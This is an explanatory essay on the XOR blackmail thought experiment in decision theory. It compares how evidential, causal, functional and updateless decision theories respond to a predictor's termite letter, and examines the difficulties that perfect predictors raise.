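# XOR blackmail as a test of updateless decision theory with perfect and near-perfect predictors

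## The letter and the decision theories it divides

XOR blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for money only if exactly one of two statements is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay. (This condition is an "exclusive or", or XOR.) Paying has no effect on termites, but once the letter has come, a homeowner who pays can infer that the house is free of them, and one who refuses can infer that it is infested. Evidential decision theorists therefore pay, while causal, functional and updateless decision theorists refuse. How much the refusal counts in favour of any of these last three theories depends a good deal on how accurately the predictor can foresee the homeowner's choice.

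Predictors came into decision theory with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if she foresaw that the agent would take that box alone. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe the dispute in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, the evidential decision theorist takes one box because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there, while the causal decision theorist takes both because the money is already in the box or it isn't. Evidential decision theorists tend to end up richer in Newcomb's problem. XOR blackmail also has a reliable predictor, but there the evidential decision theorist seems to give money away.

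### The termite story

The usual version comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have got into her house. If the rumour is true, the damage will come to $1,000,000, and she has no way to check. A predictor who is greedy, but has a strong reputation for honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter. According to the letter, the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these holds:

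1. there are no termites, and the agent will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter;
2. there are termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor then forecasts what the agent would do if she received the letter, and sends it if and only if (1) or (2) is true. The agent finds the letter in her mail and must decide whether to pay.

The predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a letter that may never arrive. An agent who would pay if the letter came is a payer even if it doesn't come, and the predictor's rule uses this disposition rather than a record of her actions.

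The amounts differ from one telling to another (Melas Kyriazi (2023), in *XOR Blackmail*, a set of lecture notes, puts the cost of the termites at 100), so letters are handier. Write *p* for the prior chance of termites, meaning the agent's probability before she knows whether a letter will come. Write *D* for the damage and *c* for the payment, with *c* smaller than *D*. The agent's response to the letter is either "pay" or "refuse". That leaves four cases:

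| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (chance *p*) | no letter, loses *D* | letter, loses *D* |
| No termites (chance 1 − *p*) | letter, loses *c* | no letter, loses nothing |

A payer sees the letter only when her house is sound, and a refuser sees it only when her house is infested. Yudkowsky and Soares give no value for *p*. They assume in a footnote that the predictor is infallible, and call it a "trivial exercise" to substitute a fallible one. An infallible predictor is awkward to specify, though the assumption looks harmless.

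### Where the scenario came from

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes the original version of the problem, which involves an artificial agent that plays the stock market instead of a house with termites. There are rumours about the chief executive of a company the agent has invested in. The agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would force him out, and expects to lose $150 million if there is one. An AI researcher, renowned for honesty, has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She learns whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. The message explains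 the whole procedure and asks for the money.

Soares and Fallenstein, who called this the Evidential Blackmail problem, wanted a case where the philosopher Ellery Eells's defence of evidential decision theory fails. Critics had long accused evidential decision theorists of "managing the news", David Lewis's phrase for choosing an act because it is a good sign rather than because it does any good. Eells had replied that an agent with enough self-knowledge mostly escapes the charge, because if she already knows which inclinations are pushing her towards an act, the act tells her nothing new about whatever caused them. The letter looked like a case where this reply fails because it ties the agent's response to an outside fact. Even an agent who knows herself perfectly can find, once she has the letter, that paying is evidence of good news.

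Yudkowsky and Soares adopted the problem in 2017, crediting it to Soares and Fallenstein and presenting it as "the XOR Blackmail". They kept its structure but changed the proportions. The researcher in the stock-market version asks for two thirds of the possible loss, while the termite predictor asks for a thousandth of it. The smaller demand makes paying feel more natural, a bit like buying cheap insurance, so the termite version is probably a better test of a reader's intuitions.

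On his page about the dilemma, Yudkowsky calls it the "termite dilemma" and objects that it "isn't what's normally understood as 'blackmail'". He does not explain the objection there, but his wording of the letter suggests why, because the predictor adds that it did not put the termites in the building. A blackmailer threatens to do harm unless the victim pays, but this predictor makes no threat, and whether the building has termites does not depend on what anyone does.

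Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a more ordinary blackmail, in which a blackmailer starts a program that will publish ruinous information unless the victim wires her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A known refuser is therefore never blackmailed, so refusal prevents the harm. Causal decision theorists pay once the program is running, because paying then does them less harm than exposure, but they refuse to pay when they receive the termite letter. Intuitions about standing up to extortion give the right answer in the termite case for the wrong reason, since refusing there does not prevent the termites.

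Yudkowsky's telling also has a slightly looser sending rule. His predictor never sends a false letter, but need not send every true one. It can write to evidential decision theorists whose buildings it has found free of termites, and their payments make its letters true. It might also write to a few refusers who do have termites, perhaps to build up its reputation, and those refusers get a valuable warning without paying. In the 2017 version the rule is "if and only if", so the predictor sends the letter every time one of the two conditions holds. The stricter rule is better for analysis because it fixes how often each kind of agent gets a letter, which the looser rule leaves up to the predictor.

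### Evidential decision theory and the case for paying

All four theories tell an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by a probability. They differ over which probability to use. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the oldest of these disagreements to the states of the world that an agent lists when she sets out her options. These states should be independent of her acts, but the theories disagree about what kind of independence is needed. Evidential decision theory requires that her acts give no evidence about the states, while causal decision theory requires only that her acts have no causal influence on them. In the termite story, the states "termites" and "no termites" meet only the causal requirement, because paying has no influence on whether there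 are termites but, given the letter, is conclusive evidence that there are none.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. She calculates each act's expected utility using the probabilities of outcomes conditional on her doing that act and on everything she has observed, then picks the act with the highest expected utility.

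With the letter in hand, the calculation is short. She considers paying. The letter has come and the predictor's rule holds, so if she pays she must be in case (1), and there are no termites:

*P*(termites | letter, pay) = 0, so the expected loss is *c* = $1,000.

Next she considers refusing. If she refuses she must be in case (2):

*P*(termites | letter, refuse) = 1, so the expected loss is *D* = $1,000,000.

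She pays, and the prior chance *p* does not enter this comparison. She would pay however unlikely she had thought the rumour, as long as she had given it some chance and the price was below *D*. This is quite uncomfortable in the stock-market version, where the agent's expected loss from the scandal before the message came was 0.4% of $150 million, or $600,000. The agent still pays $100 million, because that is less than $150 million.

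The EDT agent's conditional probabilities are both correct, and if she pays, her house really is free of termites. Her critics deny that this gives her a reason to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object that she can be exploited, because a competent predictor who knows how she reasons can take money from her whenever her house is sound, just by giving her carefully constructed good news. Her defender can correctly answer that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. The two sides disagree about whether this is the comparison that matters.

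### Three ways to refuse

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the main rival to EDT among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes CDT as judging acts by how outcomes causally depend on them, not merely by what the acts are evidence for. In the formal version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the agent draws a graph of what causes what, sets her own act, and changes only what that act affects. Paying does not affect whether she has termites, so her probability of termites after reading the letter, *q*, is the same whether she pays or refuses. Her expected loss is *qD* + *c* if she pays and *qD* if she refuses, so she refuses whatever the value of *q*.

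Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT). It grew out of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky outlined in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) and summarized as choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation. An FDT agent regards her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs or where somebody predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but as long as both work, it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other gives the same one. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. A good prediction of an agent depends on her procedure in this way, and so does the arrival of the letter,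 but the presence of termites does not. The FDT agent therefore refuses to pay, because a different output would change when she gets letters but not her chance of having termites.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay here, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference by asking each agent, after she has refused and has termites, what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and she would be $1,000 poorer. In that case the predictor would have made a mistake, though by assumption it makes none. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, and that she would still have had termites. I think FDT describes the predictor more accurately, but this doesn't improve the agent's outcome in this scenario.

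Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code *S* and an input *X* that contains all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output *Y*, and Dai asked what would follow, throughout the world, from *S* returning *Y* on input *X* rather than something else. He modeled the world as a program that calls *S* at various points, possibly including points inside a predictor. The algorithm looks for the output with the best results across the whole program. It never updates on *X* in the ordinary way, by ruling out possible worlds and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

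Soares and Fallenstein find two separate ideas in UDT. One is to treat a decision as the output of an algorithm, which UDT shares with FDT. The other is to choose policies rather than acts, where a policy is a rule fixed in advance that assigns a response to every possible observation. Dai's first version did not quite do this, since it still picked the best output for one input at a time. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the trouble with a coin toss. An agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent who optimises each response separately can settle on $10 in both cases, because she expects her counterpart to choose $10. Dai's repair, in February 2010, was to choose the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision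 Theory*, wrote the repaired version as a two-step procedure. Before any input arrives, the algorithm computes for every input-output mapping *f*

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over possible histories *E* of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the value of *E*. It keeps the mapping with the highest total. When an input comes, it looks up the response and gives it.

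The repair makes no difference to the termite letter, because the agent has a choice to make on only one observation, the letter's arrival, and her policy is either "pay" or "refuse". The UDT agent refuses because the chance of termites is *p* under either policy, and a policy of paying adds a chance of losing *c*.

UDT and FDT are hard to tell apart on this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that their preferred form of FDT also chooses policies, and that this changes nothing in the dilemmas they discuss. The two theories still differ in how an agent works out what would follow from a different output. FDT agents use a graph of dependences, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to derive such a graph in general. Dai leaned towards conditional probabilities, much as in EDT, which makes the split between EDT and UDT over the letter rather narrow. Both agents can calculate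 the probability of termites given that they are the kind who pay. The UDT agent uses her prior, where being a payer is no evidence about termites, and gets *p*, while the EDT agent does the calculation after reading the letter and gets zero.

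## Choosing a policy before the letter arrives

An updateless agent can decide how to respond to the letter before it arrives, because she judges each policy by her prior. The calculation is short when the predictor is perfect.

### Four worlds, two at a time

Apart from the agent's policy, two facts can vary: whether a letter comes and whether there are termites. Together they give four possible worlds, which Soares lists in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a written exchange with an anonymous correspondent. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) With *D* for the damage and *c* for the payment, as before, the worlds are:

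| World | Policy that allows it | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | refuse | *D* |
| Letter, no termites | pay | *c* |
| No letter, termites | pay | *D* |
| No letter, no termites | refuse | nothing |

Each row follows from the sending rule. If a letter comes and there are termites, for instance, the agent must be a refuser. In symbols, with ⊕ for "exactly one of",

letter = termites ⊕ pays,

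and any two of these facts determine the third.

The agent's policy therefore determines which two worlds are possible, but whether her house has termites determines which of the two she lives in, and the probability of termites is *p* under either policy. Soares concludes that the agent controls only whether she gets the letter. If her policy is to pay the $1,000, the letter arrives only when her house has no termites.

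A homeowner who wants to know whether she has termites can find out under either policy. If no letter arrives, a payer can infer that her house is infested, and a refuser can infer that hers is sound. Paying therefore gets the agent no extra information, as long as she knows her own policy and knows that the predictor is at work.

### What each policy costs

Weighting the losses in the table by *p* and 1 − *p* gives the expected utility of each policy:

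EU(pay) = −*pD* − (1 − *p*)*c*

EU(refuse) = −*pD*.

Refusing is better by (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive for every *p* below 1. If the house is certain to have termites, the two policies tie, because a payer never gets a letter and so never pays.

The damage *D* cancels out of the comparison, so an updateless agent refuses to pay the $1,000 whether termites would cost her ten thousand dollars or ten million. By contrast, an EDT agent holding the letter compares *c* with *D* and ignores *p*.

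If the chance of termites is 1%, a refuser expects to lose 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000. A payer expects to lose the same $10,000 plus 99% of $1,000, for a total of $10,990. In the stock-market version, a refuser expects to lose $0.6 million, and a payer expects to lose that plus 99.6% of $100 million, for a total of $100.2 million. A policy of paying therefore raises the expected loss by about a tenth in the termite version and multiplies it by 167 in the stock-market version.

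In a hypothetical group of 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, with 100 infested houses on each side, the predictor writes to the 9,900 payers without termites and collects $9.9 million. He also writes to the 100 refusers with termites. No one else gets a letter. Among people who get a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each, which makes paying look sensible. Among people who get no letter, payers lose $1,000,000 each and refusers lose nothing. Both cases compare people with sound houses to people with infested ones. Across the whole group, termites cost each side $100 million, and the payers are $9.9 million worse off.

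An EDT agent can also make this calculation if she does it early enough. The day before the mail comes, being a payer is no evidence about her house, so she would rather be a refuser. If she foresees that she will pay once she has a letter, she should be willing to spend up to $990 on a device that stops her, or up to $99.6 million in the stock-market version. An updateless agent needs no such device because she still acts on the earlier calculation after the letter arrives.

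Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason for choosing policies this way. An agent who chooses among policies can always act as if she were updating on her observations, because "do whatever would look best after updating" is one of the policies. But she can't always act as the best policy requires if she updates first. So choosing a policy can't do worse than updating, judged by the prior, and in XOR blackmail it does better by (1 − *p*)*c*.

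### Evaluating policies by evidence

So far the calculation has assumed only that the chance of termites is *p* under both policies. One can read that causally, as saying that a policy doesn't affect termites, or evidentially, as saying that it is no sign of them. An updateless agent who prefers the evidential reading scores each policy by what she would expect on learning that it was hers:

EU(pay) = −*P*(termites | payer) · *D* − *P*(no termites | payer) · *c*

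EU(refuse) = −*P*(termites | refuser) · *D*.

If her prior makes termites independent of policy, the probability of termites is *p* whether her policy is to pay or refuse, and she refuses by the same margin as before. A prior that links the two could change the answer. Independence is a natural assumption here, since nothing in the story suggests that people inclined to pay such letters are less likely to have termites.

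The EDT agent differs from her only in also conditioning on the letter. Two independent facts can become evidence about each other when someone reports on them jointly. Suppose a friend tosses two coins out of sight and truthfully announces that they landed differently. If you then see one coin, you know how the other landed, even though neither toss affected the other. The termite letter is the same kind of report, about whether the house has termites and whether the agent pays.

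*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes two easily confused steps an FDT agent can take when she imagines her algorithm giving a different output. She can cut the links between that output and whatever normally determines it, as Pearl does with acts in a causal graph. She can also forget any observations that lie downstream of the output. The post tests these steps on Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded agent only if he foresees that she will pay him once they reach town. An agent who remembers that she is already in town sees no reason to pay, whether or not she cuts the links. Unless she has already committed to paying, she will pay only if she forgets that she has arrived.

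The termite letter separates the two steps in the same way. Suppose the agent cuts the links but keeps the letter in view. If she sets her output to "pay", she still knows that a letter came and infers from the sending rule that she has no termites, so she pays, as the EDT agent does. If she instead forgets the letter, she refuses whether or not she cuts the links. Among agents who treat the letter as depending on their decision, forgetting it therefore causes the refusal. An ordinary CDT agent also refuses, but because she treats the letter as a fact about the past that her present act can't change.

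Forgetting requires returning to an earlier state of mind. This is easy in the termite story, because the agent had a prior before the letter came. The same post describes a harder case, "logical XOR blackmail", with no letter and no predictor. Very early in life, before she has heard of updatelessness, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't bring about her survival in any sense. To treat the proof as the updateless agent treats the letter, she would need the probabilities she had before she found it, and she may never have formed any. The post mentions rewinding to a past state or erasing certain arguments, but proposes no specific method.

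The evidential version has another technical difficulty. An agent who is already certain that she will refuse gives probability zero to being a payer, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein warn that this could bring back EDT's old problems at the level of policies. The difficulty doesn't arise for a homeowner who hasn't made up her mind, but it is more serious for a deterministic program that can work out its own output. The usual remedy is to make the program artificially uncertain about itself, which seems unsatisfactory to them.

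### What would have happened if she had paid

CDT and FDT agents disagree about what would have happened if a refuser with termites had paid. The predictor's rule is letter = termites ⊕ pays, so if "pays" changes from false to true, either the letter or the termites must change too, or the rule fails.

| Theory | What changes along with the act | World imagined | Loss imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
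| EDT | the termites | letter, no termites, pays | *c* |
| FDT | the letter | no letter, termites, would pay | *D* |
| CDT | nothing | letter, termites, pays | *D* + *c* |

The EDT entry in the table is what the agent believes after conditioning on paying, rather than her view of what would have happened. The worlds in the EDT and FDT rows obey the sending rule, but the world in the CDT row breaks it, because a perfect predictor never sends a letter to a payer with termites.

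In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model, the FDT agent uses the letter to identify which output she is now choosing, namely her response to a letter rather than to an empty mailbox. She doesn't use it to revise her probability of termites.

The CDT agent doesn't believe that the predictor makes mistakes, although her hypothetical contains one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to weigh her options and then throws away. Here the odd hypothetical does no harm, because it makes paying look bad, and paying is in fact a bad policy. But they describe another case in which reasoning this way leads to a bad decision. Death is coming tomorrow for an agent in Damascus, and has perfectly predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo. She can buy a truly random coin for $1 that would give her a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent turns it down.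 She knows that she is doomed without the coin, but in her hypotheticals Death's location doesn't vary with hers, so one of the two cities always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of escape without it.

The two theories also give slightly different values for refusing. The CDT agent imagines paying whether or not she has termites, so for her the advantage of refusing is *c*, or $1,000. The FDT agent reasons that a payer with termites never receives the letter, so the advantage is (1 − *p*)*c*, or $990 at a 1% chance of termites.

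The ten-dollar gap is small, but it reflects a disagreement about where refusing saves money. For the CDT agent, refusing saves $1,000 in the world she is actually in. According to the FDT agent, a refuser with termites has saved nothing in that world, because as a payer she would have had the same termites and no letter. Her policy saves money only when the house is sound, and then no letter comes. Soares blurs this difference when he tells his correspondent that whoever pays is "basically just burning $1000", whatever she has learned. A CDT agent would describe paying that way, whereas an FDT or updateless agent has to make the less direct claim that paying is part of a policy that usually costs $1,000.

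### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares's correspondent thought that perfect prediction made the problem suspect, because it lets the agent "induce a contradiction". If her policy is to refuse to pay, a world with a letter and no termites can't exist, and her own choice seems to have ruled it out. In the MIRI exchange, Soares says the problem also works with a predictor who is right only 99% of the time. But he accepts the correspondent's description and denies that it is a defect, because he thinks every decision works this way. A deterministic agent in a deterministic universe will take exactly one action, and a complete enough description of her already rules out the others. When she considers her options, she imagines one action that will happen and several that can't. He argues that we write a program to compare actions and output the best one so that it would be contradictory for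 the program to output anything worse.

The idea is less strange if one follows the predictor's reasoning. Suppose he has inspected a house and found no termites. To decide whether to write, he imagines the owner holding his letter and sees that she would refuse to pay. With neither termites nor payment, the letter would be false, and he is honest, so he doesn't send it. The owner holds a letter in a sound house only in his imagination, and her refusal there prevents it from happening in reality. Soares summarizes this as "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Ben Levinstein, his co-author on a related paper, compares the reasoning to backward induction in game theory, where players work out what they would do at a late stage that rational players would never reach.

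Soares suggests that an agent holding the letter should reason as though she didn't yet know whether her situation was contradictory. If the house is sound, the scene can only be taking place in the predictor's imagination, and refusing ensures that it never happens. If the house is infested, the situation is real, and refusing leaves her with termites she would have had under either policy. She should not tell herself that she will have no termites if she pays.

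He supports the general point with an example that has no predictor. An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would normally do, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital visit. She is also told that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck her. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, and her behaviour makes the claim true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, and the claim is false. The description is therefore consistent for an EDT agent but inconsistent for a CDT or FDT agent. Soares counts it in a theory's favour if descriptions of needless losses are inconsistent for agents who follow that theory.

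Soares and Fallenstein had earlier described a version of UDT that does this kind of reasoning with formal proofs. The algorithm is given a list of policies and a list of possible outcomes. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that adopting some policy would lead to that outcome, and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. They apply it to a true blackmail case, but it is easy to adapt to the termite case by treating each outcome as an expected value. The algorithm then starts with the best value, −$10,000, finds a proof that refusing leads to it, and refuses.

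If arithmetic is consistent, the algorithm never finds a proof that rules out a policy before it has chosen one. Otherwise, it might prove that it will not pay. Because a false statement implies anything, it could then also prove that paying leads to −$10,000. That second proof might lead it to adopt the policy of paying, which it had just proved it would not do. This safeguard requires the algorithm to tell whether a proof exists at all, which no real computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein offer the method as a definition of the best policy, and they consider even the definition incomplete.

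Soares's phrase about making bad outcomes inconsistent can't settle the dispute over the letter by itself, because paying makes a bad outcome inconsistent too. Someone who has just opened the letter most fears the world with a letter and termites. A policy of paying rules out that world but replaces it with one with termites and no letter, which has the same chance *p* and the same loss *D*. A policy of refusing rules out the world with a letter and a sound house, where the agent would lose *c*, and replaces it with one with a sound house and no letter, where she loses nothing. To see that only the refuser gains, one has to compare infested worlds with infested worlds and sound ones with sound ones. The EDT agent instead holds the letter fixed and compares an infested house with a sound one, so she could say just as fairly that paying makes the bad outcome inconsistent.

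## Why a predictor that is never wrong is hard to specify

There are eight possible combinations of whether a letter comes, whether the house has termites, and whether the homeowner would pay. If the predictor is perfect and follows his sending rule, only four of them can occur. But a decision theory also has to evaluate acts the agent won't perform, which may require considering one of the four that can't occur.

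### A payment the predictor did not foresee

A CDT agent who has received the letter and intends to refuse evaluates paying by imagining that she has the letter, has termites and pays. This combination has probability zero if the predictor is perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because the agent is considering a case she knows can't happen.

Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, defends CDT for agents who know something about how their own choices will turn out. He defines the value of an act *A* as

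V(*A*) = Σ *C*(*w*) · would_A(*w*)(*w\**) · *D*(*w\**),

where the sum runs over pairs of possible worlds. *C*(*w*) is the agent's credence, or subjective probability, that she is in world *w*. The middle term is the probability that *w\** would result if she did *A* in *w*, and the last (unlike the *D* used for termite damage) is how desirable she finds *w\**.

This formula requires credences only about which world the agent is in, so she can evaluate paying by imagining the world "letter, termites, pays" even if she gives it a credence of zero. In every world where she holds the letter, paying would leave her *c* worse off than refusing, so CDT recommends refusing even if she is already certain that she will refuse.

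Gallow uses a case with a perfect predictor to show why he trusts such hypotheticals. An agent chooses between a left-hand and a right-hand box, which always have the same contents. Both hold $100 if the predictor foresaw that she would take the left one, and $10 if he foresaw that she would take the right one. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box. Gallow asks us to imagine watching a friend make this choice while we can see inside the boxes. Whatever the boxes hold, our friend would get the same amount from either one, so paying the $90 looks like a waste. An exterminator who has already inspected the house could likewise call paying the $1,000 a waste. An EDT agent might correctly answer that an exterminator who watches people pay after getting the letter will only ever see sound houses.

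Holding facts like the letter and the termites fixed is also useful outside these puzzles. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays out $150 on heads, and an oracle who reliably sees the future says the coin will land tails. One version of CDT uses the chance of heads given that the agent bets, which is still 50%, so it values the bet at $25 and recommends taking it, although she knows she will lose. Gallow's remedy is to hold fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on the act, including how the coin lands, which makes the bet worth −$50. The same rule produces the impossible combination in the termite story, because neither the letter nor the termites causally depend on the payment.

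If the agent holds the letter, the termites and the predictor's accuracy fixed, she contradicts herself when she supposes that she pays. Gallow finds the same problem in a theory by the philosopher Reuben Stern, which holds an agent's knowledge of the future fixed while she considers her options. For example, if an oracle tells an agent that she will take $100 rather than $1, then to evaluate taking the $1 she would have to imagine taking only the $1 and also only the $100.

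Gallow thinks that if the oracle reports that the agent will take the $1, she should take the $100 anyway, because the report doesn't change what either option is worth. If she had taken the $100, the oracle would have spoken falsely or said something else. He compares her to someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting, since knowing this doesn't excuse him for staying in bed.

On this view, a CDT agent can believe that the predictor never errs and also that he would have erred if she had paid. The case she imagines, in which she pays and he errs, is possible but doesn't happen if he simply never errs, and is impossible if he couldn't err whatever she did. A description of the problem should specify which kind of perfection it means.

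### Certainty about refusing

An EDT agent who is certain that she will refuse meets the difficulty that arose earlier for policies. To evaluate paying, she needs this ratio:

*P*(termites | letter, pay) = *P*(termites, letter, pay) / *P*(letter, pay).

The numerator and denominator are both zero, so the expected value of paying is undefined. She cannot compare it with the value of refusing, so EDT does not rank the two options.

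Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the gap by excluding any act with probability zero. Their EDT agent then refuses if she is certain that she will refuse, because no other act is left, and pays if she is certain that she will pay. Either certainty would be correct, and a perfect predictor would foresee either act. They credit the general point to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who noticed in 1977 that extreme beliefs about her own conduct can lead an EDT agent to do anything.

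The usual claim that EDT pays therefore needs an extra premise, that the agent has some doubt about what she will do. If she assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to paying, then *P*(termites | letter, pay) is exactly zero and she pays. But the argument for paying fails if that probability is zero.

It is hard for a clever agent to keep even this much doubt. Suppose she starts undecided, works through the EDT argument and sees that it ends in paying. She is now certain that she will pay, so refusing has probability zero. She still chooses to pay, but she can no longer say what is wrong with refusing. In a deterministic world, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, an accurate enough description gives probability zero to every act the agent doesn't take, so an agent who understands herself better can compare fewer acts.

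One could use this to make an EDT agent refuse by convincing her beforehand that she certainly will. Yudkowsky and Soares don't credit EDT with the result, because whoever convinces her has already worked out which act is best, which is what the theory was meant to do.

### Who can receive the letter

Presentations of the problem usually assume that the letter has come and then ask what the agent should do. In many decision problems, an assumption like this puts every agent in the same position. Here, the house is sound if the agent will pay and infested if it won't. An agent who would refuse and whose house is sound never receives the letter. Adding that the house is sound therefore also settles that the agent will pay, which leaves no decision to ask about.

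It gets worse if the agent can inspect her house before she answers. The standard story forbids this, since she can't find out whether the rumour is true. If she could, she would have four ways of responding to a letter instead of two. Leaving aside the cost of the inspection, and with *p* for the prior chance of termites, they compare as follows:

| Response if the letter comes | When the letter comes | Expected loss |
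|---|---|---|
| Pay, whatever she finds | only without termites | *pD* + (1 − *p*)*c* |
| Refuse, whatever she finds | only with termites | *pD* |
| Pay only if she finds termites | never | *pD* |
| Pay only if she finds none | always | *pD* + (1 − *p*)*c* |

An agent who pays only if she finds termites never gets a letter. She would pay if her house is infested and refuse if it is sound, so neither condition for sending the letter is met in either case. Assuming that she has received the letter therefore contradicts the description of her.

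She can do this because inspecting the house lets her work out the forecast. If she gets a letter and finds termites, the predictor expected her to refuse, so she pays. If she gets a letter and finds no termites, he expected her to pay, so she refuses. Any letter he sent her would therefore be false, and he stays honest by not writing.

Even a perfect predictor may need the option of sending no letter to avoid making a false claim. Suppose the predictor must send everyone one of two letters. The first states that exactly one of the conditions "termites" and "will pay" holds, and the second states that both hold or neither does. An agent who inspects for termites before deciding whether to pay could respond to the first letter by paying only if she finds termites, and to the second by paying only if she finds none. Whichever letter she received would then be false.

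Paying only after finding termites is a silly response, since by then she knows that the money will do her no good. Yet with a perfect predictor, this policy ranks equal to refusing under the updateless calculation, because she would never be in a position to pay. This would be true even if the price were everything she owned. If there is some chance that a letter arrives by mistake, refusing whatever she finds becomes the better policy.

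### Forecasting a response to an unsent letter

The predictor has to draft his letter before he makes his forecast, because he is forecasting the agent's response to that particular text. In two of the four possible cases he doesn't send it, so nobody can see how the agent would have responded or check whether the forecast was right.

The predictor's record of true letters is evidence only about the forecasts that led him to send one. Suppose he wrongly predicts that a homeowner will pay. If her house is sound, he sends a letter, which proves false when she refuses. If she has termites, he sends nothing, and the mistake goes unnoticed. If he wrongly predicts that she will refuse, the mistake comes to light only if she has termites. A mediocre forecaster who wrote rarely, and only when he was sure, could have the same spotless record.

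Seeing the future wouldn't be enough either. Suppose he has a crystal ball that shows what will actually happen, and the payer's house is sound. If he is going to send the letter, the ball shows a payment, and the letter is true. If he isn't going to send it, the ball shows no letter and no payment, and he has told no lies. Both futures are consistent, so to work out which one his rule requires, he needs to know what she would do if she received the letter.

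Gallow describes a case where an oracle only needs to see the actual future. Santa has left two presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have to put a decorative sticker on one of them, and an oracle tells you that the one you will choose contains the toy. This ties your act to a fact outside your control, much as the letter does, since a true letter means that you will pay if and only if your house is sound. But you place the sticker whatever the oracle says, so she can always see which present you choose.

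The sticker case also shows that a causal theory's advice can depend on how a predictor knows what he knows. Gallow's CDT agent doesn't care where she puts the sticker, since the sticker can't change what Santa packed. But the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a theory in which the agent first imagines doing the act and only then takes her evidence into account. If she imagines putting the sticker on her own present and then adds the oracle's report, she concludes that the toy is hers, so she prefers to put it there. Hitchcock's theory agrees with CDT about ordinary forecasts, which don't depend causally on the act, so an agent who followed it would refuse to pay if the letter was based on a forecast. In a variant where she decides about the $1,000 whether or not a letter comes, she would pay if the letter came from an oracle who had seen her decision.

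A more practical way to forecast an agent's response is to build a detailed model of the agent, show the model the letter and observe what it does. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), considers such a predictor in Newcomb's problem. He suggests that we then have to think of the flesh-and-blood agent and the simulated one as two entities "tethered together" with common interests. If the agent might be the simulated one, her decision can affect the predictor through ordinary causation.

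In the termite story, the simulated homeowner sees a letter whether or not the house has termites, so even a refuser with a sound house can see one. But seeing a letter then no longer proves that exactly one of the two conditions holds, and EDT's probabilities of termites are no longer exactly 0 and 1. A CDT agent also gains a new reason to refuse, because if she is the simulation and the house is sound, refusing stops the real letter from being sent and saves the real homeowner $1,000.

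### Determinism and random bits

Suppose the homeowner tosses a coin when the letter arrives and pays if it lands heads. If nothing in the past determines how the coin will land, the predictor can only guess. When her house is sound and he guesses that she will pay, his letter is false half the time. When he sends nothing, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed, so it isn't clear that he has followed his rule.

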